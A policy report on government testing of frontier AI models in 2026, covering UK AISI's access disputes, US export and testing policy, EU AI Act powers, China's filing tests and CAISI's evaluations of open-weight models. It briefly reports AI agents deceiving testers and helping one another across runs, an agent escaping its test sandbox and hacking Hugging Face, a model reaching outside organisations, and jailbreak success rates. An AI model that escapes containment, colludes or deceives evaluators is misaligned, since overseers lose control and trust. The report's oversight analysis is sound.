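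The argument is weaker for open internet access. AISI was measuring ability and discovered the deception by accident, through a security alert. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they reproduced it hundreds of times in simulations that could not hurt anyone. The live connection also damaged the original measurement because it let agents in separate runs help one another.

Simulation also has limits. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the private testing company Irregular's account of problems in its own evaluations, argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers have it. In 89% of its simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and results are hard to interpret when a model recognizes the simulation.

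On this evidence, AISI was right to keep testing models without their filters and to stop giving them open internet access by default. But a model tested on a restricted network may score lower than it would if an attacker used it without that restriction, so testers will need to publish the network conditions along with the score.

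## The White House request to hold models back from British testers, September and October 2026

In September 2026 news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them. The White House reportedly withdrew the request in October after British lobbying. AISI had always depended on developers' willingness to share their models, and now it also needed the US government's consent. The US had already barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June.

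### The June ban on foreign users

On 12 June Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

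The legal basis for the order was export control law, specifically the 2018 act named in the letter from Representative Liccardo's office. US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain why the order applied to people living in America. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

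Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government's letter didn't detail its security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

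The ban lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June after a national security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to a group of American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

By Anthropic's account, the order made no exception for allied governments, so it would have covered AISI's British staff. AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The order would therefore have shut out one of the few independent bodies that could have judged how serious the reported jailbreak was. It's unclear whether AISI kept any access during those 18 days. By 25 July it was testing Mythos 5, even though the model was still restricted to selected American organisations.

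The government also gained influence over who else could use the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which partners received their restricted hacking models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that those lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that.

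### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 was for general use and Mythos 5.1, which has weaker safeguards, went only to approved American organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it was the first time the company had left AISI out.

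The first reports presented this as Anthropic's decision. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the decision had prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that people in Britain also worried that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

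Anthropic's announcement had already described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". That wording suggests a delay, but the announcement didn't mention AISI or give a date. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that neither side disclosed whether AISI would get the model later.

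Ticong also asked why Anthropic had treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5. Neither the July incident nor Anthropic's own summer pause in outside cybersecurity tests explains why American organisations could have Mythos 5.1 when AISI couldn't. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra in early September, even though its GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved in the July test. The explanation that emerged later in the month fits the facts better.

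### The request becomes public

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

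The American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure US systems were safe before developers shared the models with partners, and the US went first "because they're American companies". The official said going first had been the administration's policy with every new frontier model.

The security reason is somewhat persuasive for models that are good at hacking. Defenders need time to find and fix weaknesses, and each extra organisation with early access adds some risk of a leak or an accident. AISI had just had an accident. But AISI normally tests models on the developer's servers, and it has shared results with its American counterpart since 2024. The security reason also has little to do with AISI's work on biological weapons or on whether models behave honestly.

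Nationality is a broader reason because it would apply to even a harmless American model. Meta made a similar argument in 2024, and the Bletchley testing statement gives the idea some support.

The claim that this was existing policy is harder to assess, because no published rule makes clear whether American testers only have to go first or must finish before British testers can start. Anthropic wrote in June that both the US government and AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Those tests may have complied with a policy that only requires American testers to go first. If British testers had to wait until the American review was over, then either the review of Fable 5 finished early enough to leave AISI some time, or officials didn't enforce the policy.

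Neither company explained its position. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 supports that report. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

The date of the request is also uncertain. If the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the White House must have made it by about 1 September, more than three weeks before it became public. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release on 3 September. American officials may have finished with Astra by then, or the request to OpenAI may have come later.

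### Which models AISI missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that several independent reports describe as withheld. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted Politico's report to mean that the request covered these models and that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company confirmed this.

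| Model | Release | AISI's access before release | AISI's access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved US organisations | None, according to press reports | Tested by October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release, possibly beforehand | Tested by October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably none, but unconfirmed | Tested by October |
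| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Unclear |

The later tests were part of AISI's October investigation of the July incident. The White House's request therefore delayed AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by weeks, and AISI eventually got both models with their hacking filters off.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1, the September release, is consistent with the press accounts. Its section on outside tests of the model's safeguards names three private companies, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, but not AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards.

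AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 from the day of its release, like any other customer. But the system card shows that a tester with only this public version could easily have concluded that the model was far worse at hacking than it was. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, without getting a complete working attack from that model alone. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, produced full attacks in 245 of 250 trials in a test based on the Firefox browser. The tasks were different, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the safeguards' effect.

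AISI's own pause, which began after the July incident and lasted until about 1 October, limited how much testing it lost. Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 in August, AISI might not have run its full set of hacking tests. It might have done more tests on biology, safeguards and the model's behaviour, because those need no open internet connection.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), citing the Telegraph report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

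The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. A British official had confirmed the request to a second news organisation, but the accounts of the reversal all come from the Telegraph's report. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal. AISI's tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 give the Telegraph's report some support, but both models were already on the market, so the tests don't show that AISI is again receiving models before release.

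The terms are also unclear, and they would make a large difference to AISI's next test. The administration may now let British and American officials test at the same time, as they did in 2024. It may still insist that American officials test first but promise that they will finish sooner. Or it may have dropped the request for this group of models but kept the option of making it again.

Accounts also differ on which companies were involved. Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher writes that the White House restored access to Google DeepMind's models as well. Google DeepMind is based in London and owned by an American company. If the request covered it, the White House was deciding whether the British government could test models developed partly in Britain.

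The two governments still disagreed about regulation at the time of the reversal. Trump maintained that American developers should largely police themselves, while Narayan was about to give a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Britain seems to have regained access without settling that disagreement, which suggests that the White House was willing to treat testing separately from regulation. Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety, but that may overstate the change.

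### When a delay becomes a refusal

The White House asked the companies to delay AISI's access but, as far as the reports show, never to refuse it permanently. How much the delay matters depends on when the model is released. The June executive order allows American officials up to 30 days. If a developer has a nearly finished model 30 days before launch and American officials need 20 of them, AISI has ten days left, enough for its automated tests and perhaps a short report. If American officials need all 30, AISI starts on launch day.

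Delaying testers' access until release prevents a pre-deployment evaluation, just as refusing access would. Tests that start on launch day can still lead to repairs, but they come too late to affect the decision to launch.

A staged release reduces the harm. If a developer gives a model to a few dozen organisations two months before opening it to everyone, AISI can use those months to test it. Mythos 5.1 had no such gap, because Anthropic released the same weights to the public as Fable 5.1 on the same day.

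AISI had little formal protection against the White House request. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes didn't prevent it. Because the August testing framework was unpublished, outsiders couldn't check whether the cyber director's office was applying an existing rule or making one up.

The companies weren't legally bound to comply with the request, but the June ban had shown Anthropic what the government could do. No report says officials threatened another ban, and they may not have needed to. Annoying the British government by withholding a model would hurt a company in that position much less than losing permission to sell the model.

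Britain got its access back because it had a minister who could lobby the White House and an institute whose work American officials had reason to value. A published time limit on the American review would be more dependable than lobbying. If allies knew they would receive a model after, say, ten days, even if the review wasn't over, AISI could plan its tests and developers could set their launch dates. The White House would have to give up the power to decide case by case, which is probably the main obstacle.

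## Access backed by law in the European Union and China

The White House was able to interrupt AISI's access because that access depends on goodwill. The European Union can legally demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. China makes companies pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public. Neither arrangement is known to have produced anything like AISI's tests of dangerous abilities. The EU's powers are broad, but they are only four months old and it doesn't seem to have used them to get access to a model. China's tests are routine, but they mostly check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable.

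### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act is in force and puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can ask a developer for documents under Article 91, test a model under Article 92 and require changes under Article 93.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of scientists. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the European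 Commission's *Article 92*. The request must include the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

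Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the detailed rules do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists what the Commission may request:

- access through an API, or the access that people inside the company have
- source code and model weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

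The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the list of what it can request isn't exhaustive. It can set minimum connection speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use. It can also make the developer switch off logging when needed to keep the tests confidential, which British officials had to negotiate for in 2023.

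On paper, this access goes well beyond what any government tester is known to have received from a developer. Changing the system's state during a run requires white-box access, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned offering anything like it to the British and American institutes in 2025. However, the rules don't specify whether "access to model weights" means a copy on the Commission's computers or permission to work with the weights on the developer's, so the Commission would have to specify this in each decision.

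The access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so developers can dispute how much access an evaluation requires. A company might accept that the Commission needs a helpful-only model to test for biological risks but deny that it needs the weights. The regulation suspends the five-year time limit for fines while the EU's Court of Justice considers a challenge.

Before such an argument is over, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act. The American testing framework has no equivalent, because the June executive order rules out using its testing provisions to require a licence.

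### Can the Commission test a model before release?

The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. This seriously limits governments that want to evaluate models before deployment.

The Commission's first major inquiry concerns incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers argue the exclusion puts such testing outside the Act.

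The European Commission could reasonably claim an interest in how a developer tested a model before release, even if it can't regulate the tests themselves. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a developer can hardly do this properly if it starts only at release. This argument supports a request for test records after release better than a demand to use an unreleased model.

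Restricted models raise a related problem. Anthropic could argue that it never put Mythos 5.1 on the European market, but it did release Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, for general use. The EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. If the Commission took that view under Article 92, it could use the sale of Fable 5.1 in Europe as grounds for testing that model without its safeguards, which would be close to testing Mythos 5.1. No court appears to have ruled on either question.

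The US government could make it even harder for the European Commission to test models. If it banned the export of a model that the Commission had asked to test, the developer would have to break either US or EU rules. The Commission could fine the developer or shut it out of the European market, but it couldn't make the US government allow the export.

### The Code of Practice and its 20 business days

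The Code deals with the period before release more directly, by having developers bring in outside testers. The version published in July 2025 is voluntary. The American research centre CSET explains that companies have a strong incentive to sign, because EU regulators will assume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

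Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. The developer chooses these evaluators, so the Code doesn't guarantee the AI Office a role in the tests. Under the Code, testers should get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, output probabilities and written reasoning. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A developer that has never built a helpful-only model could therefore supply one that still refuses some requests. Developers also promise not to store or analyse the testers' inputs and outputs without permission.

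How much of this a tester receives depends on the word "appropriate". The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through one of three standards:

| Standard | Meaning in the Code |
|---|---|
| Best practice | What developers of the most capable models accept as the best methods at the time |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
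| More innovative | Methods that go beyond the state of the art |

Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as matching their three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and suggest reserving the highest level for cases such as a sudden jump in ability. The Code itself doesn't assign activations to one standard and helpful-only models to another, or specify when a developer has to move up to a higher standard.

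The lowest standard is also partly circular, because best practice means whatever developers accept. If they all gave testers shallow access, shallow access could become best practice. The requirement that access be suitable and necessary should prevent the worst version of this, but somebody has to enforce it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a broader form of this complaint, arguing that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over and that developers don't have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public list of these decisions, which would make them visible without dictating how developers make them.

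Under the Code, testers should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days only as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less. Anthropic had already signed the Code when it gave AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise, because AISI may not have been one of the evaluators it was relying on to satisfy the Code. The Commission also couldn't yet enforce the rules. Still, signing the Code didn't make 20 business days the normal length of a government test.

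Developers can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when a new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raise no materially new danger. The second is when the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The first exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of an old model. The second could matter more for the newest models, since few organisations can test them.

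### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. The implementing regulation, with its longer list of what the Commission may demand, took effect eight days later. The office is small for the job. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), although it can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

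The Commission's first step, in August, was to demand details of cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices from leading developers, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she described requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays.

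These are Article 91 requests, which can lead to an Article 92 evaluation if the answers are inadequate. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any such evaluation by early December. This isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, because the law was designed for the Commission to ask for documents first, and the requests were only a few months old. But it means that nobody outside the Commission knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

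### Five months to get Mythos

The EU got access to two of the most capable models of 2026 through negotiation. The access went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

In May, a month after AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access too. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office had its new powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

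Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that at the start of June Anthropic was preparing to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of Mythos. The two still had to arrange secure access on the European side. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

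CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained in June that ENISA was spending weeks petitioning Anthropic, a private American company, for access. It wanted the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking ability itself. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic probably wasn't responsible for the whole delay, because the US restrictions imposed in June also kept Mythos 5 from foreign users.

It's hard to tell whether the new law helped. ENISA received Mythos 5 about six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand it, so Anthropic may have preferred to agree before it had to. But Anthropic had already offered access in the spring, and OpenAI supplied Astra within about a week of its release without any known dispute. The Commission hasn't explained what led to the agreement.

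Neither case was a pre-deployment evaluation. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 three months earlier and replaced it with Mythos 5.1 nine days before Regnier's announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing, so the model's safeguards may have been on or off.

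No public source confirms that the AI Office itself has tested a restricted model from 2026. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring, but it's unclear whether the AI Office's evaluators used it.

### China's filing tests

China has had compulsory testing of AI services for longer than the EU. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which are legally binding, took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices.

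The company does the first round of tests itself or hires someone to do it. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out what these tests have to cover, and a national standard in force since November 2025 keeps the same general approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and has to meet these targets:

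| Test | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is there to stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything remotely political.

Officials then question the service themselves, usually through a test account or an API that the company provides. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff in the regulator's local offices were asking models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data and safety procedures.

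China's filing process gives the regulator black-box access to the product with its safeguards on. Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2024 document requires companies to hand over weights or a version without safeguards as part of a filing. The regulator also has a broader power to inspect services, and companies must then explain their training data and algorithms and provide "necessary" technical support. An official could try to use that power to get deeper access, but no such case seems to be public.

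The filing tests mostly check whether a model's safeguards work, so a version without safeguards would be useless for most of them. This also makes the tests a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Suppose a model could do 60% of the tasks in a test of weapons knowledge but refused 95% of them, the rate the Chinese target requires for forbidden questions. It would score 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. The regulator would have good reason to approve the chatbot but would learn almost nothing about what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. This is a particular concern in China, where several leading developers publish their weights.

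China's measures don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a very capable model kept inside the company would not have to go through the filing tests. Similarly, the EU's powers may not extend to a model still in development.

| | EU, Article 92 | China, filing |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Law since August 2023 |
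| Who tests | AI Office or experts it appoints | The company, then the internet regulator |
| Main subject | Compliance and large-scale risks | Forbidden content and refusals |
| Deepest access provided for | Weights and employee-level access | Queries to the finished service, plus documents |
| Before public release | Disputed | Yes |
| Known use on a model | None announced | Routine |

China's law has begun to address wider risks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but it doesn't set up a test for dangerous abilities. In November the government's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards apply before release, they could extend testing to models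 not yet offered to the public.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Some officials and legislators now want testers to work inside AI companies instead of waiting for a developer to send them a model, though none of these plans is law. In the EU, Hungary has proposed placing European safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. The AI Office is considering a milder version. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent outsiders would get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether these evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, what they could publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

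Embedded evaluators could follow a model through its development instead of having to do all their work in the last week before launch, but they might become too close to the people they are assessing. The AI Office raises the possibility of rotating them and imposing a waiting period before they change jobs.

Three proposals in the US Congress would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

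| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposal | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The MONITOR Act would strengthen testers' bargaining position the most, because a developer that withheld a helpful-only model or allowed only three days of testing could be refused permission to launch. The SAFE AI Act would probably do more to make the tests thorough, although that depends on what evaluators could access. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, American testers would have to rely mainly on voluntary agreements until the middle of 2028.

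## Tests with the weights in hand: DeepSeek, Kimi and other open models

As far as is publicly known, no developer of a closed model has given government testers a copy of its weights. Several Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download, so a foreign government can test these open-weight models without asking. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. All of them came after release, and CAISI could do them because the companies had already made the models public, not because a developer granted it access.

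### What CAISI measured

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI started with three DeepSeek models and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

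In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's best earlier model. Both models solved 40% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark. On another, Kimi solved 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. In CAISI's test for political bias, Kimi's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. The two used different tests. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it, even with the weights.

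CAISI combines many tests into one figure using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It then finds the values that best fit the results and rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

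CAISI's most detailed report on a Chinese model since then covers GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI is not a neutral party. When its first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". But other governments can download the same weights and check CAISI's results. UK AISI did so with its own hacking tasks, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, the British testers found the model closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's results for an unreleased American model this way.

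### How CAISI used the weights

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API, and warned that tests through the API might give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in much the same way.

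This gave CAISI control over the version it was testing and kept its questions private. It doesn't seem to have used the weights for much else. CAISI says it didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in refusals removed, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning in its announcements about the DeepSeek and Kimi models. So although CAISI had white-box access, it could have run most of its published tests by sending prompts and reading the answers.

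Removing the refusals would probably have made little difference for hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions in one test, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that required a working attack. Training it on similar tasks could still have raised its score.

The gap is more serious in biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker but not how much it knows about dangerous biology. CAISI could have found out, without anyone's permission, by removing the model's refusals and checking its answers. It may have done so privately.

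The comparison with American models was reasonably fair on this point. In the ability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outside filters but left their trained refusals in place, as with GLM-5.2. In the safeguard tests, it used their public versions with the filters on.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint results on 23 July, so they tested the model without the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released the weights afterwards. The institutes haven't explained how they got access to the model, or whether Moonshot knew who was using it.

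UK AISI and CAISI (2026) ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3, which they attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". CAISI therefore based its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and the estimate is less certain than those for other models.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards points for each stage of a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, in which the model runs code of its choice, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI used on Claude Mythos Preview, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

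These results showed that K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking. The tests did not cover biology or systematically examine K3's safeguards, although the safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the hacking tasks. AISI planned to repeat its usual tests once it could download the weights. Neither institute seems to have published a fuller report on K3 since.

### A faulty first test of GLM-5.3

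Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Those controls seem to have been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the tests.

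CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking. The assessment appears in NIST's news list, but GLM-5.2 was still the last model on CAISI's evaluations page in late November.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and at first got a very different result. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the testers then read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades its work, and attacks it didn't submit earned no points.

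The fault was in the software around the model, which had mishandled its written reasoning. The testers changed three settings, two of which passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and ran the tests again without any fine-tuning. GLM-5.3, which had done much worse than GLM-5.2 before the change, now averaged 8.34 points to GLM-5.2's 3.37.

GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 5.22 points, or 33%. The Japanese testers may have had Anthropic's filters on, which would have lowered that score. But CAISI measured 38% for Opus 4.8 with the filters off, still well below the 52% GLM-5.3 scored in the Japanese test.

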